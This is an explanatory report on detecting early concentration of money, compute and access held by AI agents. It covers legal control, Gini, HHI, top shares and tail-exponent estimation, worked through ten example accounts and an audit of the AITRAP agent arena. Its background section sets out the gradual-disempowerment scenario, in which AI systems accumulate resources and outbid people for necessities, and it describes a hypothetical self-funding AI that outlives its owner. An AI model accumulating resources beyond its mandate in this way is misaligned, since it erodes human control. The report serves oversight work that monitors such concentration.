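# Detecting early concentration of resources held by AI agents

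## AI agents as holders of resources, and what early concentration means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as paying, trading or renting computers, with little human input for each step. Developers now routinely give such agents the means to pay. AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets an agent manage a crypto wallet. ElizaOS, a programming framework, includes an agent that issues new tokens and manages the market for them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists these and several more. Once many agents hold money, researchers can ask how evenly it is spread among them and whether the gap between the largest holders and the rest is growing, as economists have long done for households and firms.

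Early concentration is the stage at which the largest holdings are already growing faster than the others but do not yet make up most of the total. Detecting it first requires defining what it means for software to hold resources.

### What an agent holds

An agent-held resource is money, compute or access that an agent can spend or use without new human approval each time, whoever legally owns it. Compute is processing time on computers, which most users rent from a cloud company. Access usually takes the form of a credential, such as an API token, which is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service. The holder is the unit whose resources one counts, and it can be an account, an agent or an operator. An operator is the person, company or program that controls one or more agent accounts, and it may well control many that look separate.

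A service that opened in April 2026 lets a coding agent spend a user's money and obtain compute and access. According to Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and programs, the user signs in with the payments firm Stripe and asks the agent to build something. The agent searches a catalogue of services, opens a Cloudflare account for the user, buys a web domain, starts a paid subscription and receives an API token, which it uses to put the finished program online. The user must accept the terms of service and may have to grant permission or add a payment method, but no other step needs a human. The user pays the bill, but the agent never sees the card number because Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token. By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider.

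Suppose this user has $50,000 in the bank. The agent can access $100 of it per provider per month, and only that smaller amount counts as agent-held. A monitor that recorded the full bank balance would greatly overstate the agent's resources.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *SoK*, a survey of security problems in agent commerce. Their "autonomous financial agent" runs on large language models, keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and needs no human approval for each transaction. That excludes trading tools that wait for a human to confirm, bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only give advice. They also distinguish four levels of autonomy. At level 0, the agent recommends and a human acts. At level 1, it carries out types of transaction that humans have approved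 in advance, within strict limits. At level 2, it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, and humans review its work periodically. At level 3, it runs a whole portfolio towards goals that humans set. Agents at levels 2 and 3 clearly hold resources. How much a level 1 agent holds depends on its limits, so an agent with standing permission to spend $20 a day on data holds only $20 a day.

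### Ownership and control

None of this makes the agent an owner. The law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, and does not recognise them as persons who can own or transfer assets (*Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, 2026). An agent that operates an account does so on the account holder's authority, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes in asking whether people may choose an agent to exercise their own account rights. An agent could not easily get round this by forming a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical "Orphan AI" and concludes that, under existing rules, it could not establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee it.

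*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AIs would run, and that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. This is still only a proposal, and even under it, the final owner would be a human identified in the public record.

Control of a digital asset is a question of fact, separate from legal ownership. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines it as the ability to exclude others from the asset or give them access, and to put the asset to the uses it is capable of, according to JD Supra's *Law Commission's final report on digital assets*. A panel of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which issues guidance on law and technology, has since described how such control works in practice. The stated purpose of the UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* is to help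 courts identify the legal owner. Control is therefore evidence of ownership, but one party can control an asset that another owns.

The panel also distinguishes stronger and weaker kinds of control. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), someone who knows the password to a bank account lacks genuine control of the money, because the money is a debt that the bank owes, and deleting a ledger entry does not cancel the debt. Someone with the private key to a crypto wallet, the secret number that authorises transfers, can move the asset whatever a court decides. An agent with a bank login likewise depends on the bank's cooperation, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that some banks have begun to block other firms' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised.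 Nobody can block an agent in this way if it alone holds a private key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls such unilateral control a poor fit for agents and recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved counterparties and a way to revoke access in an emergency.

Control is the only workable basis for measuring concentration. AI agents cannot hold legal title under current law, so a measure based on title would put their total holdings at zero, however much money they moved.

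Control in this sense still falls well short of independence. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the common marketing claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent transact without a human approving each step, but the operator can still switch off the agent's servers. This would be less true of the hypothetical system in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) than of ordinary deployments. That system seeks out funding, pays its own server costs and outlives its owner, so it might have no operator left to switch it off.

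### Why the distribution matters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for concern. It argues that economies serve human wants largely because they need humans. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms produce those things. If AI does the work for less money, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms lose much of their reason to cater to them. This doesn't require any AI system to scheme, because firms hand decisions to AI to avoid falling behind competitors that do.

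In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms while AI systems command a growing share of resources and make a growing share of economic decisions. GDP would look healthy throughout, and ordinary economic figures could miss the change entirely, so Kulveit and colleagues ask for new measures, including AI's share of GDP and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities. The argument is about where growth leads, so it does not depend on agent payments being large today. But it assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

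Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about the total resources that AI commands, however they are divided among agents. A million agents with ten dollars each command as much as one agent with ten million, and agents with equal holdings could still crowd people out. Concentration adds a different danger, because a single large holder can move prices or withhold supplies without coordinating with anyone. It may also arise without anyone intending it. Arbel and colleagues observe that an agent needs resources whatever its goal is, above all compute, without which it cannot run. They expect badly governed A-corps to squander their money, lose out to competitors and disappear. They count this in the scheme's favour, since the survivors would have coherent goals and respond to legal penalties. But unless new entrants keep arriving, the same process would also leave the resources with fewer holders.

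*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, the disparities between people and organisations that arise from unequal access to agents: whether they can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Concentration of agent-held resources concerns how money, compute or access is distributed among the agents themselves. Either problem can occur without the other. Every adult in a country might have the same agent with the same abilities, and a few of those agents' accounts might still come to hold most of the money. Or one rich firm might own all the good agents but give each a budget of five dollars, so that no single agent holds much.

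Differences in capability between agents may lead to concentration of resources. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones, and each loss moves a little money to the stronger side.

### Two meanings of "rich get richer"

People use the phrase for two different processes. In the weak sense, larger holders gain more in absolute terms. If two accounts holding $1,000 and $100 each earn 5%, the first gains $50 and the second gains $5. The gap in dollars widens, but each account's share of the total stays the same. Economists call this proportional growth, or Gibrat's law, meaning that the expected percentage growth rate doesn't depend on the holder's size. Larger holders can also gain more in absolute terms while inequality falls. If the smaller account had earned 20%, it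 would have gained $20, still less than the larger account's $50, but its share of the total would have risen.

In the strong sense, larger holders gain at a higher percentage rate than smaller ones. This faster-than-proportional growth makes shares diverge, and the largest holder's share rises for as long as it continues. A monitor that used the weak sense would almost always raise an alarm, because nearly any set of savings accounts meets it.

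It is hard to predict whether resources held by AI agents will become concentrated, so this has to be measured. Sharp and colleagues report research in which adding agents improved performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on the harder ones, which would favour holders who can afford many agents. They also report that returns may diminish sharply when the agents are much alike, because their outputs overlap. Large firms may profit from a loop in which more users bring more data and more data brings better agents, while falling prices for running models help newcomers.

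### Ten accounts at two dates

Consider ten invented agent accounts.

| Account | Balance at date 1 ($) | Balance at date 2 ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 151 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 24 | 26 |
| 6 | 20 | 21 |
| 7 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 351 | 404 |

The second column of balances follows from the first by a fixed rule, with no luck in it. Multiply each balance by (balance ÷ 12)^0.1 and round to the nearest dollar. In logarithms:

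change in log balance = 0.1 × (log of starting balance − log 12)

The 0.1 is the growth slope b, the coefficient from regressing each holder's change in log size on its starting log size. A slope of zero would mean proportional growth. With a slope of 0.1, an account twice the size of another has a growth factor about 7% higher over the period, since 2^0.1 is roughly 1.07. The largest account therefore grows by 26%, the second by 17%, and the smallest not at all.

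The largest account's share rises from 34.2% ($120 of $351) to 37.4% ($151 of $404). If all ten accounts had grown at the same rate to reach the same total, about 15% each, the largest would have gained about $18 and the smallest about $2. The rich would have gotten richer in the weak sense, but the top share would have stayed at 34.2%.

An observer who sees only the balances at date 2 can tell that the top account has 37.4% of the money, but not how it got there. The account may have grown faster than the rest, as it did here. But an operator could instead have paid in $151 the day before, with no growth, or the account could have been losing share for months. The balances at one date reflect all past growth, deposits, withdrawals and luck combined. Balances for the same accounts at several dates would show growth over time, but without a record of transfers, a deposit between two dates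 can be mistaken for growth.

Snapshots also change slowly, even when growth rates differ greatly. Between the two dates, the largest account grew by a quarter and the smallest did not grow, but the top share rose by only about three percentage points. An observer looking for the largest account to hold a majority would have to wait several more such periods.

The statistics that could detect the process earlier fall into four types. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all holders, from 0 when they all have the same amount to almost 1 when one has everything. Concentration measures, such as the top share and the Herfindahl index, show how much of the total the few largest holders have. Tail exponents describe how quickly holders become rarer as holdings get larger. Growth measures, such as the growth slope, test whether a holder's percentage growth depends on its starting size.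 The first three types need balances from only one date, but growth measures need balances for the same accounts from at least two.

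## Gini coefficient, Herfindahl index and top shares

Anyone with a list of agent accounts and their balances can compute the Gini coefficient, the Herfindahl index (HHI) and the top shares in minutes. The results are harder to interpret, because a small number of accounts, many empty accounts and the omission of a few very large ones all distort them, not always in the same direction.

### The formulas on ten accounts

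The Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by the poorest fraction of holders, for every fraction from 0 to 1. In the ten-account example, the poorest five accounts have $77 of the $351 at date 1, so the curve is at 21.9% when the fraction is 0.5. At date 2 they have $79 of $404, or 19.6%. If all ten accounts were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal, because any fraction of the accounts would hold the same fraction of the money. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve.

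An equivalent definition is easier to compute. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, write the coefficient as the expected gap between two randomly chosen holders, divided by twice the mean:

Gini = average gap between two holders ÷ (2 × average balance)

For a list of n accounts, the usual version of the Gini averages the gap in balances over all n × n ordered pairs, including each account paired with itself. Ten accounts make 100 pairs. At date 1 the average gap is $29.38 and the average balance is $35.10, so the Gini is 29.38 ÷ (2 × 35.10) = 0.42. At date 2 the average gap is $37.00 and the average balance is $40.40, so the Gini is 0.46.

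The HHI is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = (share of holder 1)² + (share of holder 2)² + … + (share of holder n)²

The HHI at date 1 is 34.2² + 17.1² + 11.4² and so on down to 3.4², or 1,810, and at date 2 it is 2,009. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same HHI, which is 5.5 at date 1 and 5.0 at date 2.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders whose shares add up to more than half of the total.

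| Statistic | Date 1 | Date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| HHI | 1,810 | 2,009 |
| Top-1 share | 34.2% | 37.4% |
| Top-2 share | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Top-4 share | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 |

If all accounts grow by the same percentage, their shares stay the same and none of these statistics change. The Nakamoto coefficient is the least sensitive of them because it can only take whole numbers. If the example's growth rule continued, the coefficient would stay at 2 until the fifth period after date 1, when the largest account's share would pass 50% and the coefficient would drop to 1.

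Adding the same amount to every balance lowers the Gini, even though the dollar gap between any two accounts stays the same. Giving $10 to each of the ten accounts at date 1 would lower it from 0.42 to 0.33.

### Which holders move each statistic

Moving $5 from account 2, which has $60, to account 1, which has $120, raises the HHI by 53 points and the Gini by 0.003. Moving $5 from account 10, the smallest, to account 5, in the middle of the ranking, raises the HHI by 14 points and the Gini by 0.014. The first transfer therefore raises the HHI almost four times as much as the second does, but the Gini a fifth as much.

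The two measures differ because a transfer changes the Gini by an amount that depends on how many ranks separate the two accounts, however rich they are, while it changes the HHI roughly in proportion to the difference between their shares. That difference is large only when one of the accounts is among the largest holders. In the example, account 1 contributes 1,169 of the 1,810 HHI points at date 1. By date 2, its contribution has risen by 228 points and the other nine accounts' combined contribution has fallen by 29.

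The Gini is very sensitive to empty accounts because it counts the whole ranking. Adding 90 empty accounts to the ten raises the Gini from 0.42 to 0.942 at date 1, and at date 2 it is 0.946. The same growth that moved it by 0.04 now moves it by 0.004, which few people would notice. The empty accounts do not change the HHI, the top-k shares or the Nakamoto coefficient, but they do change the share held by a top percentage of accounts. The top 10% used to be one account with 34.2% of the money, and is now ten accounts with all of it.

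Vynyavskyy, Kitzler and Haslhofer (2026), in *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness*, reconstructed the token holdings of more than 116 million Ethereum accounts. The great majority held less than $100, and the top 1% controlled 99.03% of the token wealth. Most of that top 1% were exchanges and automated finance protocols. Many of these hold assets for large numbers of users, so the 99.03% figure depends partly on whether each is counted as one holder or many.

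Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, shows how differently the Gini and HHI can behave on the same data. It is divided into marketplaces called subnets, where some participants run AI models, others grade the results, and both put up tokens as stake. Lui and Sun (2025), who work at FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI, measured the stake in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025 in *Bittensor Protocol*. The Gini was nearly the same for most subnets, with a mean of 0.98 and a median of 0.99. The HHI averaged about 1,380 points but ranged from 335, equivalent to about 30 equal holders, to 9,997, where a single wallet held almost all the stake.

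Lui and Sun also calculated the smallest fraction of wallets that together held 51% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, it was under 1%. This measure is close to a Nakamoto coefficient, but because it is a fraction of wallets, it depends on whether empty accounts are counted. In the ten-account example, the two accounts that hold a majority are 20% of the holders, but only 2% of all accounts when the 90 empty ones are included.

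A monitor could exclude accounts below a minimum balance, but the choice of minimum affects the result. Dropping the accounts below $20 at date 1 leaves six, and the Gini falls from 0.42 to 0.35 while the HHI rises from 1,810 to 2,485. Anyone publishing such figures should state the minimum and keep it fixed.

### Limits set by the number of holders

The Gini coefficient reaches its maximum, (n − 1)/n, when one of n accounts has everything. That maximum is 0.9 for ten accounts and 0.5 for two, so a Gini of 0.5 can mean complete monopoly in a group of two or fairly ordinary inequality in a group of a thousand.

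The HHI cannot fall below 10,000/n, its value when n accounts hold equal shares. This minimum is 1,000 for ten accounts and 500 for twenty, so doubling the number of equal accounts halves the index even though the money is spread just as evenly. In the Bittensor data, subnets with more wallets tended to have a lower HHI (the correlation was −0.67). The minimum can explain little of that in the larger subnets, since it is only 33 points for 300 wallets.

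Multiplying the Gini by n/(n − 1) raises its maximum from (n − 1)/n to 1. This is equivalent to excluding the pairs that match an account with itself, whose gap is always zero. In the example, this leaves 90 of the 100 pairs, and the Gini becomes 0.465 at date 1 and 0.509 at date 2.

Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed why researchers need this adjustment when they compare groups of different sizes. When incomes follow any of three common distributions, the unadjusted Gini is too low in small populations, and Deltas argued that this holds far more generally. The bias had often misled economists about trends in industry concentration. When firms enter a market, for example, the unadjusted Gini may rise only because n has increased. In shipping cartels, Deltas found that the relative sizes of firms followed the same pattern in large and small cartels after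 adjusting the Gini and accounting for market characteristics.

The adjustment reduces the bias but does not always remove it, and the remaining bias can be upward or downward. Vila and Saulo prove that the adjusted Gini is right on average when balances follow a gamma distribution, a skewed shape whose upper tail thins out quickly. They also show that it is biased for two standard distributions of whole-number counts. For a mixture of gamma populations, *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) found a consistent upward bias. Such a mixture may well describe agent accounts if hobbyists' agents with a few dollars share a platform with trading agents that have thousands. The adjusted Gini could then be somewhat too high for a small group of accounts.

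### Heavy tails and missing giants

The n/(n − 1) adjustment does not correct the error that arises when the largest holders are missing from the data. In a heavy-tailed population, a very small number of holders have much of the total, and most small samples do not contain them.

The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of holders larger than x falls as x to the minus alpha. Alpha is the tail exponent, and a lower value means a heavier tail. For alpha above 1, the true values follow directly from it:

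Gini = 1 ÷ (2 × alpha − 1)

share of the top fraction q = q^((alpha − 1)/alpha)

With alpha at 1.1, the Gini is 0.833 and the top 1% hold 65.8% of the total. Two sets of simulations show what an observer would measure on average. *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, 2017) uses the Gini with the small-sample adjustment included. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) computes the top 1% share.

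| Holders observed | Average measured Gini (true value 0.833) | Average measured top-1% share (true value 65.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 53.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.790 | 58.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.802 | 59.2% |

Even with ten million holders, both statistics come out too low. When alpha is below 2, the variance of the balances is infinite, and Fontanari and colleagues prove that estimates of the Gini are then no longer distributed symmetrically around the true value. Most estimates fall below it, while a few samples that include an exceptionally large holder give estimates well above it.

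Taleb and Douady give a separate reason why samples underestimate the top share on average. A very large balance adds to both the top group's money and the total, so each additional one raises the share by less as it approaches 100%. A sample with several very large balances therefore overestimates the share by less than a sample with none underestimates it.

This matters for agents because the number of observable accounts may grow quickly. In this model, an observer who goes from 1,000 accounts to 100,000 should expect the measured top-1% share to rise by about 13 percentage points, even though the underlying distribution is the same. By comparison, the faster-than-proportional growth in the ten-account example raised the top account's share by only three percentage points. Taleb and Douady conclude that nobody should analyse year-on-year changes in such shares without an adjustment.

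The warning applies to the share held by a top *percentage*. The share held by a fixed number, such as the top four, tends instead to fall as accounts join, because each newcomer smaller than the fourth-largest adds to the total but not to the top four's holdings.

Combining data sources has a similar effect. Suppose accounts 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10 are on one platform and the other five are on another. The richest fifth of each platform is then a single account, with $120 on the first and $40 on the second. The average top-fifth share at date 1, weighted by the money on each platform, is 45.6%. If a monitor merges the two lists, the richest fifth becomes accounts 1 and 2, and its share is 51.3%, although no money has moved. Taleb and Douady prove that, in general, the weighted average for the parts never exceeds the figure for the whole.

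The simpler way to deal with these biases is to compare random samples of equal size from the accounts at both dates. Both readings will still be too low, but by about the same amount if the shape of the distribution has not changed. The other way is to estimate alpha first and calculate the Gini or the top share from it. In simulations by Fontanari and colleagues with alpha at 1.2, the ordinary Gini needed at least 80 million observations to be as likely to fall within 0.02 of the true value as the alpha-based estimate was with 100. But the simulated data followed a Pareto distribution exactly, which real balances may not do, and an alpha estimated from few accounts has errors of its own.

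The bias shrinks quickly as alpha moves away from 1 and is weak near 2. Taleb and Douady chose an alpha of 1.1 as a low value that the evidence on wealth could not rule out, and they acknowledge that published estimates are nearer 2. They add that uncertainty about alpha, or a mixture of populations with different alphas, increases the bias.

### Merger thresholds

The best-known thresholds for the HHI come from US merger control. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission finalised in 2023 presume a merger between competitors to be illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set these levels at 2,500 and 200. The National Law Review describes a second test, under which the presumption applies if the merged firm would have 30% of the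 market and the HHI would rise by more than 100.

The second Trump administration kept these guidelines, The Global Legal Post reports, and they still shape how the agencies review deals, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*.

The 100-point test covers only the increase in HHI that a merger causes. It therefore doesn't apply to the ten accounts, which have not merged, although their HHI of 1,810 at date 1 and its rise of 199 by date 2 would otherwise be high enough to raise concern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, combining shares of a and b raises the index by 2ab, so a firm with 20% that absorbs one with 5% adds 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points. Lawyers can calculate this increase before the merger. A rise in the HHI of agent balances could have many causes, and the 100-point threshold was not designed to distinguish them.

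The 1,800 level does not suit lists of agent accounts either. It applies to shares of a market, where firms compete for the same customers. A list of agent accounts need not be a market. One agent may be buying data while another trades tokens, and a large balance gives neither of them power over the other's customers. The floor is also a problem, because five accounts with identical balances have an HHI of 2,000 and would count as highly concentrated.

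The Department of Justice traces the 1,800 and 100-point thresholds to its 1982 guidelines. The agencies relaxed them in 2010 and restored them in 2023, each time to decide which mergers deserved suspicion. No one derived them from evidence about when concentration starts to reinforce itself. A monitor of agent accounts would have to find its own thresholds by checking how often a given rise in concentration occurs when growth is proportional.

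### When every holder is in the data

One of the first records of resource concentration among AI agents comes from AITRAP, a small public arena. Its 22 agent seats, each running a different language model, earn credits by adding steps to a shared network of reasoning. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) covers the platform from October 16 to October 25, 2026.

Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created AITRAP, runs it and introduced the rule changes that the audit evaluates. According to the paper, Lei operates none of the 22 seats but created several test entries through one of them. The second author has no role in the platform, and the data come from its public interface.

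The audit measured an activity score, which is each seat's accumulated credits after taxes, refunds and bonuses. The top four seats had 97.2% of the total score on October 19 and 49.4% on October 25. The platform made two sets of rule changes between those measurements. Late on October 19, it replaced a steep tax on daily earnings, which had rates up to 98%, with a milder one that had a top rate of 75%. Two days later, it raised the rewards for some kinds of contribution and, in the same update, changed how some of the agents choose their actions. Lei and Lei acknowledge that, because the changes were bundled together and there was no comparison group, nobody can tell which change mattered or whether the share would have fallen anyway.

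The top-10 share after the changes was still 92% to 93%. Lei and Lei did not keep the October 19 snapshot, so they have no top-10 figure for that day, but it must have been at least 97.2%, which was the top-4 share. The top-10 share therefore fell by between four and eight percentage points, while the top-4 share fell by 48. Most of the share lost by the top four went to the next six, and the bottom twelve seats still had only 7% or 8% between them. Calculated from these shares, the Nakamoto coefficient rose from at most 3 on October 19, when the top three must have had at least 72.9%, to 5 on October 25.

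The Gini of the score was 0.577 on October 25. The audit gives no Gini for October 19, but it must have been at least the share held by the top k seats minus k/n, where n is the number of active seats. If the same 22 seats were active, the top four held 0.972 of the score, so the Gini was at least 0.972 − 4/22, or 0.79. After the changes, the Gini of the number of entries each seat had created was 0.745, higher than that of the score, so measured concentration also depends on which resource one counts.

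Lei and Lei report a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.72 for the Gini of 0.577. They used a bootstrap, drawing 22 seats at random from the 22 and putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appeared more than once and about a third did not appear at all. They calculated the Gini of 10,000 such samples and took the range containing the middle 95% of the values. Because the interval includes 0.7, they call their prediction of a Gini above 0.7 inconclusive.

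But the data cover all 22 seats, so the Gini of 0.577 has no sampling error as a description of the arena on October 25, and it is below 0.7. The remaining doubt is about measurement, because a public disclosure on the platform suggested that some seats belong to one entity. If they do, the Gini would be 0.625 and the top-4 share 56.7%.

The interval makes sense only as an estimate of the Gini that the same rules would tend to produce with another set of agents, not of the Gini among the current ones. Taleb and Douady insist on this distinction in their reply to people who defend concentration figures on the grounds that the data are complete. They give the example of an insurer that has had a year with few claims. Its recorded profit is exact but is a poor guide to the risks the company carries, and the next year may look entirely different.

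Even for that second question, the AITRAP interval is probably too narrow. The bootstrap treats the seats as independent draws from a larger population, but they earn credits by building on one another's work under common rules. It also cannot produce a seat larger than the largest one in the data, so it cannot account for very large holders missing from the sample.

To judge whether a few agents could dominate the arena today, one needs the actual shares, and an interval around them only confuses matters. Judging whether concentration will continue requires learning about the process that produces the shares. A better bootstrap for this would resample whole seats with their scores at both dates and calculate the change in the Gini each time. After the second rule change, the three Gini readings for AITRAP were 0.582, 0.579 and 0.577. Each has a wide interval if one treats the seats as a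 sample, but the same seats appear in all three, so the uncertainty about the change could be much smaller than the separate intervals suggest.

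## Tail exponents estimated from few accounts

An observer who knew the tail exponent, alpha, of a Pareto population could use it to calculate the Gini coefficient and the top shares, and so allow for very large holders missing from the data. But the observer has to estimate alpha from the largest accounts, and there are always few of them.

### What alpha implies

In a Pareto tail, this formula holds for every balance x above some minimum:

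share of holders above x = (x ÷ minimum)^(−alpha)

Doubling x cuts the number of holders with more than x to a half if alpha is 1 and to a quarter if alpha is 2. Among 1,000 holders, the largest typically has about 32 times the minimum when alpha is 2, 100 times when it is 1.5, and 1,000 times when it is 1.

When alpha is above 1, the mean is the minimum multiplied by alpha ÷ (alpha − 1). Otherwise the mean is infinite. The variance is finite only when alpha is above 2. The top shares follow from the formula in the previous section.

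| Alpha | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Variance | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | infinite (finite just above 2) | 10.0% | 31.6% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 21.5% | 46.4% |
| 1.2 | 6 | infinite | 46.4% | 68.1% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | no fixed value | no fixed value |

Any actual list of balances has a finite average. When the distribution's mean is infinite, that average doesn't converge as the list grows, because a longer list tends to include an even larger balance, which pulls the average up again. Similarly, when alpha is 1, the top 1% share slowly approaches 100% as the list grows.

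Small changes in alpha are worth detecting in this range, because a fall from 1.5 to 1.2 more than doubles the share of resources held by the top 1%.

### The Hill estimator

The usual way to estimate alpha, which Hill proposed in 1975, relies on a convenient property of logarithms. Choose a threshold somewhere in the tail, and let k be the number of accounts above it. For each of those accounts, take the natural log of its balance divided by the threshold. The chance that this log ratio is more than t is the chance that the balance is more than e^t times the threshold, and for a Pareto tail that is

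(e^t)^(−alpha) = e^(−alpha × t)

This is the exponential distribution, whose mean is 1 ÷ alpha. The average log ratio therefore estimates 1 ÷ alpha, and turning it upside down gives the estimator:

estimated alpha = k ÷ (sum of the k log ratios)

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of alpha that makes the observed balances most probable. Their "alpha" is the exponent of the density, which is one higher than the tail exponent used here, so comparing published figures requires checking which exponent each paper reports.

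Inverting the average log ratio to estimate alpha biases the estimate upward, because low averages raise it by more than high averages lower it. Suppose alpha is 1, so the true average log ratio is also 1, and half of all samples give an average of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. The estimates of alpha are then 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

For an exact Pareto tail, the estimate has a mean of alpha × k ÷ (k − 1) and a standard deviation of alpha × k ÷ ((k − 1) × √(k − 2)), which is close to alpha ÷ √k when k is large. If the true alpha is 1.5, the estimates behave as follows.

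| Accounts above the threshold (k) | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.53 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| 320 | 1.50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.05 |

Small samples therefore make the tail look thinner than it is, which understates concentration, as small samples also do with the Gini and the top shares. This bias can also produce a false trend. On a platform that grows from 9 tail accounts to 50, the average estimate drops from 1.69 to 1.53, although the true tail has not changed. Multiplying the estimate by (k − 1) ÷ k removes the bias.

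The noise remains, and it is a much larger problem than the bias. A single estimate from 50 accounts has a standard deviation of about 15% of alpha. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 observations as a rule of thumb for reliable estimates because the average error in their examples is then about 1%, but that figure describes the bias.

In the ten-account example, the threshold is the smallest balance, $12, which leaves k = 9. At date 1, the log ratios range from 2.30 for the $120 account to 0.08 for the $13 account and sum to 7.89. The estimate is 9 ÷ 7.89 = 1.14, or 1.01 after the correction. At date 2, the sum is 8.67, so the estimate is 1.04, or 0.92 after the correction. The standard error is a little under 0.4 at both dates.

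*Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (Munasinghe, Kossinna and colleagues, 2020) uses a different formula that gives the same result. It counts the smallest account as well, so the first estimate is 10 ÷ 7.89 = 1.27, and then multiplies by (n − 2) ÷ n to get 1.01. The paper also covers a method that estimates the exponent from the average balance. This method gives 1.52 for the ten accounts at date 1, but it can never return a value below 1, so it would miss the tails that matter most.

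Treating the ten accounts as a sample from a Pareto population gives a 95% confidence interval for alpha at date 1 of 0.52 to 2.00. At the lower end the population mean is infinite, and at the upper end the richest 1% hold only a tenth of the money. The implied Gini is just as uncertain, falling from 0.98 at an alpha of 1.01 to 0.56 at an alpha one standard error higher.

Between the two dates, the growth rule in the example increased every log ratio by 10%, apart from rounding, which divided alpha by 1.1. Alpha fell by 0.10, about a quarter of one standard error, so someone who saw only the two estimates would have no reason to think anything had changed.

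### How many accounts a comparison needs

Suppose a monitor wants to detect a fall in alpha from 1.5 to 1.2. It tests at the 5% level, so it reports a change in only 5% of cases when there is none, and it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The standard normal values for those two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. With k tail accounts in each snapshot, the squared standard error of the difference is (1.5² + 1.2²) ÷ k, so

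k = 2.8² × (1.5² + 1.2²) ÷ (1.5 − 1.2)² = 7.84 × 3.69 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 320

The monitor needs about 320 tail accounts at each date, or about 250 if it tests only for a fall in the exponent. If the tail is the richest tenth of accounts, 320 tail accounts means 3,200 accounts in total.

Detecting a smaller change, such as the exponent's fall from 1.14 to 1.04 in the ten-account example, would require roughly 1,750 tail accounts at each date. AITRAP, the arena in the previous section, has 22 seats. Even if all 22 were in a Pareto tail, a monitor could reliably detect only a fall by a factor of about 2.4 or more, such as from 1.5 to 0.63.

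These figures assume that the two snapshots are independent samples. When the same accounts appear in both, the two estimates of alpha share much of their error, so the change between them is less uncertain than either estimate, by an amount that depends on how noisy growth is. But an observer who can follow individual accounts can also measure their growth directly, without estimating alpha.

### Choosing where the tail starts

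The calculations so far take the threshold as given. Real balances rarely follow a Pareto distribution all the way down, so the analyst has to choose where the tail begins. A threshold that is too low distorts the estimate by including accounts that don't belong to the tail distribution, while one that is too high makes the estimate noisier by discarding usable accounts. Clauset and colleagues tested this on simulated samples of 2,500 observations. Their estimates became inaccurate quickly as the assumed threshold fell below the true one, but only slowly as it rose above it, so it is safer to set the threshold too high than too low.

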